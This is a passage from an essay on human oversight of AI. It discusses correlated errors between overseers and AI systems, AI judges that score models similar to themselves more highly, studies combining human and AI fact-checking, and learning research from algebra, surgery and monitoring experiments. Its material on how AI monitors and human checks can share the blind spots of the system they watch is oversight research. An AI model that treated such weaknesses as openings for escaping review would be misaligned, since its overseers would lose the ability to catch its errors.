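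The experiment used one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment's main lesson for overseers is the modest one that working separately did not make people's errors unrelated.

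### People share their training too

Errors can be correlated because of shared sources as well as intrinsic difficulty. Knight and Leveson let the students use any reference books they liked, as professionals would, so a gap in a standard textbook could have left several of them with the same gap in their knowledge. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including those textbooks, and can pick up the same gaps. People now also learn from models, either directly or through material that models helped to write.

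One objection is that keeping AI out of overseers' training may achieve little if overseers who never used AI already share many of its errors. Human overseers have always shared teachers and textbooks, and AI systems learned from the same human record.

A traditionally educated overseer should not count as independent until someone has compared the overseer's errors with the AI's. But shared textbooks cannot explain all of an AI's errors. For example, an AI tool might misread scans from one brand of machine because it was trained on few of them. No textbook teaches that mistake, so traditionally trained radiologists have no particular reason to make it and are well placed to catch it. Trainees who learn to read scans from the tool's answers may pick up the same mistake.

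An AI tool can also spread a mistake more widely than a bad teacher can. A bad teacher misleads one class, and a colleague from another hospital may notice the result. If both hospitals train people with the same tool, the colleague may have learned the same mistake, which makes a second opinion less useful. Experiments on inherited error are needed to measure how often people adopt an AI's mistakes. As the objection implies, those experiments need a comparison group trained without AI, because human and AI errors would overlap somewhat anyway.

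### Using other AIs as the check

If it is hard to make human overseers independent of the AI they supervise, a company might use a different AI to check it. This would be cheap. Models from different developers might also have different weaknesses, and researchers can measure whether they do.

Goel and colleagues developed a measure of similarity for multiple-choice questions. They calculate how often two models would choose the same option, using the probability that each model assigns to every option. They then subtract the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy, and divide by the largest excess possible:

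similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right on 90% of two-option questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Zero means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, while simpler measures of shared error ignore the difference.

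Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation could reflect quality, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers accounted for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a Qwen model gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was clearly better on the multiple-choice version of the test. The bias also appeared between models from different families, so choosing a judge from another company does not remove it.

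These models are now old, but a more recent experiment also found shared errors. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using five coding agents, running 23 models, as the programmers. They asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

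Using different agents did not prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Among pairs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent. Many of the programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by using the circle that passes through all three, but the points of a long, flat triangle fit inside a smaller circle.

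Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues took majority votes in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all individual failures, and voting, which works well against unusual errors, removed much of its effect. The worst groups still failed 419 times because most of their members shared the same mistake, which voting cannot correct.

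A second AI is a useful check, but a company can't assume that it is independent of the first. Ghanem argues, in an article that proposes tests but doesn't run them, that conventional program analysers and formal proofs offer more independence for the kinds of fault they cover, because they don't rely on learned judgment. People would still decide what the system should do, be responsible for the result, and have the power to stop it.

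An overseer who trained with one company's model and now supervises another's may still share the second model's errors, because both models may make the same mistakes.

### What people added at Google DeepMind

People who are less accurate than an AI can still contribute if their errors differ enough from the AI's. Jain and colleagues tested this with 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. An AI judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common answer among the usable judgments, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that gave that answer.

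The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time when working alone. Jain and colleagues then let a majority vote of people decide wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Combining the two this way raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

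The combination worked because people's errors were only partly correlated with the AI's. In a second round, people without help misjudged 32.7% of the low-confidence sentences, and 38.5% of those the AI had misjudged. If the errors had been unrelated, the two figures would have been equal. The difference is small, especially compared with Ben's in the worked example, where his error rate was 20% and his miss rate was 80%.

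But the method sends people only the cases where the AI is unsure. The reported accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 errors, more than half of them on sentences that nobody would have reviewed because the AI's confidence was above the cut-off. The researchers also chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured its success, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new material.

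The second round also compared nine kinds of AI help with no help. Only showing people the AI's web searches and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. They improved where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right but worse where it was wrong. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not remove this effect.

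When the majority votes came from people who had seen only the evidence, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the extra two points, since this experiment was open to people who had taken part before.

Practice did appear to matter in the final round. People working without help now got 82.7% of all sentences right, up from 75.1%. On the low-confidence sentences they scored 74.1%, and seeing the evidence no longer gave them a clear advantage. Seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, had made little overall difference to less practised people, but it now lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

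The design can't show what kind of practice had made the participants better. They came from a pool of people who had worked on earlier rounds, some with AI help and some without, and on fact-checking tasks for other teams. They could also join more than one experiment in the final round. More capable people may have been more likely to return. The result therefore doesn't show whether people should practise with AI or without it. Higher accuracy alone also doesn't show whether practice made their errors more or less like the AI's.

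### A harder test across several tasks

Fact-checking may suit this approach unusually well, because anyone can search the web. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jain also led, tested it on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people. On the main test set, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of people 49.9%. The best way of combining them was right 69.3% of the time, only 0.4 points better than the AI alone.

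People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so even always picking the right answer when either had it would have given only about 78% accuracy. People were also wrong on roughly 71% of the items that the AI got wrong (the miss rate), although they were wrong on only about half of all items. Similar arithmetic for the online workers that Shi and colleagues studied gives a miss rate of 63% and an overall error rate of 37.5%.

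Eckhardt and Lee would predict some of this overlap, because the test mixed fairly easy questions with some that nearly everyone got wrong. On one set of expert-level questions, both people and the AI scored below 20%. The overlap therefore doesn't show that people and the AI shared particular misconceptions.

The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to where people could help. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the system had no reliable way to select cases for human review. Yet people's strengths best complemented the AI's on two of those tasks. In one, people were better at noticing social manipulation, and the AI was better at noticing technical threats.

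Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on items where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on items the AI got right, where accuracy rose 17.4 points. On items it got wrong, accuracy rose 5.3 points, which could have been chance. People improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, which is not the skill an overseer needs most.

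The participants were not experts, the researchers tested only one model, and the experiment was far too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points reliably. Specialists might add much more on the science questions. Still, the results suggest that the success in fact-checking won't automatically carry over to other kinds of oversight.

### When agreement looks like confirmation

Overseers can also misjudge how strongly the AI's agreement supports their own judgment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it using separate evidence, the chance rises to 83%.

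Now suppose the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray in the same way. The second flag then adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent evidence will believe the chance is 83%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in other settings where people combine information from several sources.

Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of a person who counts twice the evidence that they and the AI share. Its central quantity is overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, AI help improves the person's decisions. When overlap is intermediate, a stronger AI helps, but a weak one makes the person's decisions worse because the double counting does more harm than the new evidence does good. When overlap is high, the person does best without the AI until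 the AI is good enough to decide alone. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse for seeing the AI's answer.

In the model, success is measured by the accuracy of decisions, and people never learn to use the AI better. Overlap is also treated as roughly constant as AI systems improve, as long as those systems draw on the same pool of information. But Amin and colleagues note that overlap can change when people shift their attention to different evidence. Training alongside an AI could cause such a shift. If trainees learn to look for the signs the AI uses and ignore the rest, they will learn less from its agreement, though they may find it just as reassuring.

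## When worked examples and scaffolds build skill

An AI assistant can show a trainee finished solutions or help while the trainee works. Psychologists studied both kinds of help for decades before chatbots existed, mostly with schoolchildren and students. Their findings don't establish how AI affects professionals, but they suggest which kinds of AI help are likely to teach the trainee and which only get the work done.

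### Studying a solution instead of finding one

A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution. People who guessed which word went with "whale" remembered the answer better than people who simply read it. That result may not apply to worked examples, because guessing a word takes little effort, while solving an unfamiliar equation can take all of a beginner's attention.

Suppose a beginner has to find x in (x + b)/c = d. She subtracts b from both sides, sees that this doesn't isolate x, and tries something else. Meanwhile she has to remember the goal and what she has already tried. This search fills her working memory, the limited store in which people hold what they are thinking about, so she may reach the answer without noticing what kind of problem it was. A more experienced student recognises the type and knows to multiply by c and then subtract b. Psychologists call this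 remembered pattern a schema. A worked example shows the steps, from (x + b)/c = d to x + b = cd to x = cd − b, so the beginner can concentrate on the pattern.

Sweller and Cooper (1985), in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, tested this idea in five experiments. The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students. The more experienced students were better at recalling equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. In the other four experiments, students needed much less time to study a worked example than to solve a conventional problem, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. The fifth experiment held study time equal. According to Matuschak's notes on the paper, students in that experiment who had studied examples took about half as long on the test problems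 and made a fifth as many errors.

These gains appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. A student who had studied the solution above should be quick to solve (x + p)/q = r, but might do no better than a student who hadn't on x/c + b = d, where the two steps come in the opposite order. Sweller and Cooper thought that people may learn general rules only after a lot of practice on a wider range of problems. That is a serious limit for overseers, who need to notice faults unlike any they have studied.

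Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 55 studies of learners from primary school to university. They measured the effect as

g = (average score with examples − average score without) / standard deviation of scores,

where the standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores vary. The average g was 0.48. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied examples would beat about 68% of the comparison group. Examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it.

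The size of the benefit also depends on what worked examples are compared with. The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples* describes a typical experiment in which one group alternates between studying examples and solving problems, while the other only solves problems. Reed, Corbett and colleagues (2012) compared worked examples with a stronger alternative, a computer tutor that offers hints while students solve algebra problems. Students who worked only with the tutor spent longer on the initial problems, but then asked for fewer hints and made fewer errors during practice. On later tests, the groups were equally good at constructing equations. So when learners can get good hints, worked examples may mainly save time.

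### Help that hinders more advanced learners

The same examples can stop helping people who already know more, or even hold them back. *The expertise reversal effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) named this pattern. The explanation again involves working memory. Someone who already has a schema must read steps they don't need and reconcile them with their own method, which takes up attention they could have used for something new.

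Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. More support helped learners with little prior knowledge by about 0.51 standard deviations and hurt those with a lot by about 0.43. Assuming a bell curve as before, the average advanced learner with high support would beat only about a third of advanced learners with low support. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. It may therefore be weaker for drafting contracts than for writing programs, although nobody in these studies was learning to do either at work.

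In the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, "expertise" means knowledge of a specific task, not high-level professional expertise. A senior lawyer might therefore benefit from a worked example of an unfamiliar kind of contract, while a second-year trainee might be better off drafting a routine lease without one. There is no exact point at which a learner stops being a beginner, so a teacher has to keep checking.

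### Help that fits the learner and then goes away

Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the idea of scaffolding in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (1976), after observing a tutor teaching children a construction task. They defined it as help that lets a learner do something "beyond his unassisted efforts". University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists the six things they thought a tutor does: interest the child in the task, simplify it, keep the child working towards the goal, point out differences between the child's work and the ideal solution, limit frustration, and demonstrate an ideal version. An AI that hands over a finished draft does only the last of these. It can't point out where a trainee's work falls short until the trainee has produced some.

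Later researchers usually add that the help must fit the learner's current ability and fade as the learner improves, so that the learner takes over responsibility. The evidence for both conditions is weaker than their popularity suggests.

The evidence for fitting help to the learner came largely from a 1978 experiment with 32 children. Tutors gave some of them more help after a failure and less after a success. Hendrick notes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that the reported advantage of this approach, 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, is implausibly large and that each group had only eight children.

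In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the 1978 experiment with 285 three-year-olds. Tutors either demonstrated the task, gave verbal instructions, alternated between the two, or adjusted their help after each success or failure. The tutors followed their instructions 68.9% of the time, close to the original tutors' 70%. When the children worked alone, those who had received adjusted help did no better than the others. According to Hendrick, the results for the other three groups closely matched those from 1978. The eight children who received adjusted help in 1978 had been unusually active, so the original effect may have been due more to those children than to the teaching.

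The test involved one simple rule and very young children, some of whom had trouble paying attention, so it doesn't show that all adjusted help is useless. But a company can't assume that an AI tutor will teach well just because it gives trainees more help after each mistake.

Research on fading has also produced conflicting results. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2015) found that whether help faded accounted for 30% of the variation in outcomes, and it advised against fading help on a fixed schedule. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, by Belland's group, covered 35 studies and found that adjusting help to the learner's performance worked better than a fixed schedule. But the group's 2017 meta-analysis of 144 experiments, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based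 Scaffolding in STEM Education*, found that it made no clear difference whether the help changed over time or what rule governed the change. In that analysis, computer-based scaffolding had an average effect of 0.46 standard deviations, and adults benefited most.

Fading may matter less than teachers believe, or other differences between the studies may have hidden its effect. Gidalevich and Kramarski (2018), in *The value of fixed versus faded self‑regulatory scaffolds*, directly compared fixed and faded help among fourth graders solving maths problems. Children whose help faded became better at making sense of problems than those whose help stayed the same, particularly in the long term. But they were no better at judging whether their own solutions were right, which overseers also need to do.

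In the experiments behind the 2017 result, students got help while they worked out solutions themselves. The result therefore doesn't show that people learn equally well when a machine produces every solution, even at a company that never plans to withdraw AI help.

### Constant feedback

People learning with AI can also get feedback on every attempt, often within seconds. Research on movement suggests that this much feedback can hinder learning. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite describe the guidance hypothesis, which predicts that feedback helps learners who use it to reduce their errors but harms those who come to rely on it. People who are always told how far off they were have little need to sense it for themselves.

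In a 1990 experiment described in Texas Wesleyan University's textbook on motor learning, Winstein and Schmidt told some people the result of every attempt at a movement and told others the result of only some attempts. People who got feedback on every attempt improved faster during practice, but those who got less feedback did better on a later test. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite then gave people either physical guidance or information about the result, each at a high or a low frequency. They concluded that their findings supported the guidance hypothesis.

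An AI that marks each fault in a program as soon as a trainee overseer types it would be the equivalent of constant feedback. The trainee would fix many faults but get little practice at finding them, and someone who later checks AI-written code has to notice faults that no tool has marked. But judging a program takes far more knowledge than moving an arm, so these experiments don't show how often a programmer should get feedback.

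### Struggling before seeing the answer

Research on productive failure suggests having learners attempt a problem they probably can't solve before they receive instruction, rather than starting with a worked example. The attempt is supposed to show them what they don't know, so that they pay attention to the right parts of the explanation. Sinha and Kapur concluded in a 2021 meta-analysis that, on average, people understood more when they tried problems before instruction rather than after it.

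Experiments on the subject used to be scarce. Darabi, Arrington and Sayilir (2018), in *Learning from failure*, found 62 relevant publications from a decade of research, but only 12 reported experiments usable in a meta-analysis. They also describe "unproductive success", in which people perform well in the short term but learn nothing lasting. The programmer who handed hundreds of small repairs to Claude could be an example.

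The two schools disagree less than they seem to, because supporters of worked examples mainly object to leaving beginners to solve problems without guidance, and productive failure always ends with guidance. Their main dispute is whether guidance should come before or after beginners try a problem themselves. Productive failure resembles the judge-first procedure that Recchia and colleagues used, but productive failure is meant to help the person learn.

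In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven called the problem of how much to help a learner the assistance dilemma. Too much help takes away the thinking that produces learning, and too little leaves the learner stuck or practising mistakes. Researchers know that the right amount depends on many conditions, such as prior knowledge, but they have no general rule for finding it. Hendrick quotes David Wood, who helped originate the idea of scaffolding, admitting 25 years after the 1978 experiment that he could not say in advance how long to let a learner struggle.

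### An AI-drafted contract as a worked example

Suppose a trainee lawyer has to draft a contract for a hospital buying scheduling software. She describes the deal to an AI system, which returns a 20-page draft. One clause caps the supplier's liability at the fees it received in the past year. She reads the draft, changes a few names and sends it to her supervisor. The draft could serve as a worked example, but only if it is correct and comes with an explanation of its steps, she has to explain it in her own words, and the AI gives her less help as she improves.

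Most of the draft is probably sound, so ordinary AI use often meets the first condition. Barbieri and colleagues found that correct examples alone taught more than incorrect ones or a mixture. But a textbook author checks an example before printing it, and this trainee has no checked version of the draft. For example, the draft might omit a needed exception to the limit on payments for cases where the supplier leaks patient records, and she would have to notice the omission herself.

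A flawed draft can be useful for teaching. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 42 papers that compared examples containing errors with correct examples or problem solving. The flawed examples had a small average advantage of 0.136 standard deviations, and they worked better when learners had to explain the error or were given an explanation. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a University of Maine at Presque Isle summary of another 2025 review, recommends asking why a step is wrong and how to fix it, and warns against overwhelming beginners. A supervisor could therefore give the trainee a draft with a known omission and discuss it with her afterwards. This differs from ordinary AI use, where nobody can explain the omission because it hasn't been identified.

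The draft also doesn't show how anyone would arrive at it, just as x = cd − b alone doesn't show the steps that lead to it. The trainee can't tell why the limit is one year's fees, what the supplier would have accepted instead, or which clauses the hospital could give up. She could ask the AI, which, unlike a textbook, would answer as many follow-up questions as she liked. That makes the second condition easy to meet. But if the AI overlooked leaked records when it wrote the clause, it may well overlook them again when explaining it.

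Ordinary AI use doesn't require trainees to explain anything back, and the evidence that they should is more mixed than the usual advice to "explain it in your own words" suggests. In the meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues, worked examples helped less when students were also prompted to explain them to themselves, perhaps because the prompts took up attention that beginners needed for the example. But learners who are given explanations explain less to themselves, according to two papers by Schworm and Renkl listed in LearnLab's *Worked examples*. Prompts did help with flawed examples, and any AI draft may be flawed, so the case for asking a trainee to justify a clause is stronger when an AI wrote it than when it comes from a checked textbook.

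The AI's help also doesn't fade as the trainee learns. The AI will write the whole contract on her first day and again three years later, when she may be better off without it. Her employer has little reason to change this, since she would work more slowly alone. Studies of AI tools don't necessarily test fading either. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* tested second-language writers after their AI coaching had ended but did not vary how quickly the help faded.

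In the classic experiments, students studied a solution and then solved a similar problem. The clearest difference here is that the trainee never drafts a contract herself, but moves on to another one that the AI drafts. An easy improvement would be to have her study one AI-drafted clause, put it away, and write the corresponding clause for a different deal. Or she could draft the clause first and then ask the AI what she had missed, as in productive failure. Both would take more time than accepting the draft. Experiments with AI tutors test more directly whether such methods work.

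A trainee programmer would be in much the same position, with the advantage that a faulty program can fail as soon as someone runs it, while a missing clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later. But a test reveals a fault only if someone thought to test for it, and a trainee who has never written such a program may not know what to test.

### How much people learn, and whose mistakes

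These studies mostly measure how much people learn. Barbieri and colleagues looked at mathematics performance, and Belland's group looked at cognitive outcomes such as understanding of principles. Almost none of this research tests whether learners make the same mistakes as the teacher or the example.

Average scores can hide the difference, as they did for Anna and Ben, the two overseers with equal error rates. One group of trainees might learn from AI drafts that never exempt leaked records from the limit on payments, while another learns from contracts a lawyer has checked. Even if nearly everyone in the first group repeated that omission, the two groups might score equally well on a drafting exam. A meta-analysis of exam scores would then count the two kinds of training as equally good.

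Worked examples may be especially likely to pass on mistakes, because they teach by getting learners to adopt the pattern they see. If the pattern contains an unnoticed mistake, a trainee who learns it well may learn the mistake too. The experiments that Alemdag and colleagues reviewed come closest to addressing this question, since learners did see wrong solutions, but the average reported in the review is for how much people learned from those solutions. To find out whether people copied the errors, researchers would have to compare the specific mistakes each learner made afterwards with those in the examples.

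## Whether checking work can replace doing it

A trainee lawyer who approves AI-drafted contracts gets plenty of practice at reading contracts but almost none at writing them. That may not matter if she will only ever have to judge drafts, unless people learn to judge contracts mainly by drafting them. Surgery is the best-documented case of trainees who went from doing the work to watching it, although the change was caused by a robot under a surgeon's control, not an AI.

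### Watching a robot operate

In open surgery, a senior surgeon and a resident (a doctor in specialist training) often both have their hands in the patient. The resident starts with the easier parts and takes on harder ones as their skill grows. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls the robot's arms from a console. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, explained on Robohub that the robot lets one surgeon do most of the operation.

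*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident who will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic surgery. Her supervisor knows she needs practice, but he also knows she would be slower and make more mistakes, and he can take back control by tapping a screen. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

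Beane's main study of the problem, *Shadow Learning* (2018), combined two years of observation at five sites with interviews at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. The approved way to learn, by gradually doing more of each operation, worked for open surgery but not for robotic surgery. Only a minority of residents became competent with the robot. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* reports Beane's estimate that at most one in five did, even at top institutions.

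The successful residents used irregular methods that their hospitals tolerated. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed away from the patient, for instance by annotating recordings of expert operations. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although policy required it. Some urology residents managed this by rotating into departments whose senior surgeons knew less about the robot. These surgeons were less able to notice lapses, and so more willing to let the residents operate.

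These methods left the profession with overspecialised surgeons and too few experts to meet demand. The successful residents may also have been more talented or determined than the others, so their methods might not work for everyone. Beane studied whether residents learned to operate, but someone who watched hundreds of robotic operations might become good at telling when one is going wrong without ever becoming a surgeon.

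### Less autonomy, and what happened to patients

Trainee autonomy is the extent to which a learner decides and acts alone on real work. It has fallen in American surgery. *Comparison of Outcomes of Abdominal Wall Reconstruction Performed by Surgical Fellows* attributes the decline to limits on residents' working hours, patient safety campaigns, and the policies of Medicare and other health insurers, which have little to do with robots.

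*Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology* cites a 44% fall in the urology operations that residents completed on their own. In their final year, 64% of residents said they could not independently remove part of a kidney with the robot. In another survey, only 7.7% of surgical residents felt confident performing common procedures alone, and those residents had done significantly more operations without help than the others. Directors of fellowships, the advanced training that can follow residency, judged 66% of new fellows not ready to operate unsupervised for 30 minutes.

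Most of these figures measure confidence, which can differ from skill. Less confident residents are also more likely to apply for fellowships, so fellowship directors see a disproportionate number of them. Researchers have to look at patient outcomes to find out whether surgeons have become worse.

*Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes* (Oliver, Kunac and colleagues, 2022) used records from US veterans' hospitals from 2004 to 2019. Patients had no higher rates of death or complications when residents operated alone than when a senior surgeon took part. Senior surgeons presumably left residents alone with cases they could manage. With that qualification, the result suggests that hospitals could allow residents more autonomy without harming patients. It doesn't show how patients later fare under surgeons who had too little autonomy in training.

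Kelz, Niknam and colleagues (2020), in *Duty Hour Reform and the Outcomes of Patients Treated by New Surgeons*, did look at later patients. In 2003, a reform cut the working hours of surgical residents throughout the United States. Kelz and colleagues took almost 1.5 million older patients and compared new surgeons with experienced ones, both before the reform and several years after it. They calculated

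effect of the reform = (new − experienced, after) − (new − experienced, before),

where each term is the death rate of that group's patients within 30 days of surgery. Subtracting the experienced surgeons' results removes improvements in medicine that benefited everyone. If shorter training had produced worse surgeons, the gap between new and experienced surgeons should have widened. It did not change significantly. Patients of surgeons who trained after the reform did need somewhat more resources, with costs about $255 higher.

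This is good evidence against the more alarming predictions. But residents can work fewer hours and still do a fair share of the operating, and deaths within 30 days are a crude measure of skill. Most importantly for overseers, all of these surgeons had operated on many patients before they worked independently. The study by Kelz and colleagues suggests that somewhat less practice can be enough, but a programmer who only ever approves an AI's code might get no practice writing it.

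### The case for teaching people only to check

An overseer only has to judge whether a person or an AI has performed an operation or written a contract well. If people can learn to judge such work without learning to do it, much of the worry about lost practice is misplaced.

One argument that checking work can replace doing it is that a solution is often far easier to check than to find. For example, to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person trying the prime numbers in order has to reject 22 of them before finding that 83 works. Confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Where AI output is similarly easy to check, overseers can reliably approve work they could not have produced.

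In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying that younger colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

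Chehade offered a recollection and no data, but the general point is plausible. Professions often drop old skills, and a trainee shouldn't spend years on a technique merely because older colleagues did. But keyhole surgeons replaced one way of operating with another, so they kept learning what their own mistakes led to. The precedent shows that a fallback skill can become unnecessary once the new method has its own fallback, but not that people who have used neither method can supervise the new one.

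Research on gymnastics judges gives mixed support to the common claim that a good critic needn't be a good performer. In a video test, judges who could perform a balance-beam skill themselves were better at judging it than those who couldn't. In another comparison, judges with higher licences did better, but being able to perform the skill made no difference. *Kicking in or kicking out?*, a study of rugby, found that people's own playing skill predicted how well they could foresee the outcome of an action, but their experience of watching did not. Some of the performers' advantage may come from bodily knowledge that has no counterpart in reading a contract.

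Teachers can train checking by itself. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025) describes a course of practice in which novice programmers only had to locate bugs. They read short programs that ran without error messages but contained a logical mistake, and they were not allowed to change the code. This isolates the skill a code reviewer needs. But the researchers told the novices that each program contained exactly one bug, which made the task easier than reviewing AI-written code, where the reviewer doesn't know whether there are any bugs or when to stop looking.

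### What is hard to check

Checking an answer is easier than finding it when the answer can be tested directly, as when someone multiplies 83 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8,051. Likewise, if an AI critic points out that two clauses in a contract contradict each other, a reader can confirm it in a minute. But an overseer who approves the contract accepts that it has no serious faults. To check that, the overseer has to think of what could be wrong and look for each possibility, including missing clauses, which is closer to finding a solution than to checking one.

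People who do the work learn of such possibilities as they go. Beane describes Callen Anthony's study of an investment bank that used software to help value companies. Most junior analysts pulled reports from the software and passed them to senior partners, who did the analysis. In one group, the juniors ignored this practice and worked through the valuations with the partners. This was slower and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch, but the group discovered that different software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. Beane notes that the group might never have found this if its members had stayed in their separate roles.

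Experienced people may redo work even when their job is only to oversee it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often checked every test individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, or about concentrating on borderline cases. These participants could grade the tests themselves. A novice would also lack the time to regrade everything, and would have little idea of where to look.

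Some overseers must also take over when a system fails, so they need to be able to do the work, however they best learn to judge it. Beane, in *Operating in the shadows*, studied surgical teams who normally used well-maintained robots but sometimes had to use an unreliable one. Patients did just as well with the unreliable robot because staff did a lot of extra work that often went unnoticed. People who had only watched a good robot might not have known what to do. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox recommends that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer.

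### An experiment on doing and monitoring

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to train one group to do a task and another to check it, then test how well each group finds errors. Kessel and Wickens (1982) made this comparison in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, using 18 students and a simple tracking task.

A target moved around a screen, and a cursor had to follow it. Some students steered the cursor with a joystick, while others watched a simulated autopilot steer it. Every so often, the cursor began to respond differently to the controls and became harder to steer, and the students had to press a trigger as soon as they noticed. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, an account of the same work, combined accuracy and speed into one score:

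score = 10A − t,

where A is accuracy, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, and t is the average delay in seconds. A student who caught every change instantly would score 10, and one who guessed and took five seconds would score 0.

The experiment lasted six days. One group steered for three days and then monitored for three, another did the reverse, and a third monitored throughout. Students who steered detected changes faster and more accurately than students who monitored. When the first group switched to monitoring, it also did better than students who were monitoring for the first time. The third group got no reliable benefit from its three earlier days of monitoring. Students who had monitored first had at most a brief advantage when they began to steer, which was gone by the second day of testing.

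So people who did the task learned to monitor it, but those who monitored learned little about doing it, as we would expect if the ability to check work develops from doing it. But each group had only six students, and following a dot is very different from reviewing software. Kessel and Wickens also thought that people who steer can feel changes through their hands, which isn't possible when reviewing a contract. Feeling can't fully explain the result, though, because the first group kept its advantage after it stopped steering.

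Gawron (2019) reviewed other research on failure detection in *Is Something Wrong?* and called it "both sparse and contradictory". In one simulator experiment, 15 professional pilots missed some failures in the part of the aircraft's movement they controlled by hand but none in the part under automatic control. In another experiment, people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they ran the engine task manually but less than 40% when they monitored an automated version. Gawron favours the engineer William Rouse's explanation that controlling a system helps people notice failures if it gives them useful clues and leaves them enough attention to use those clues.

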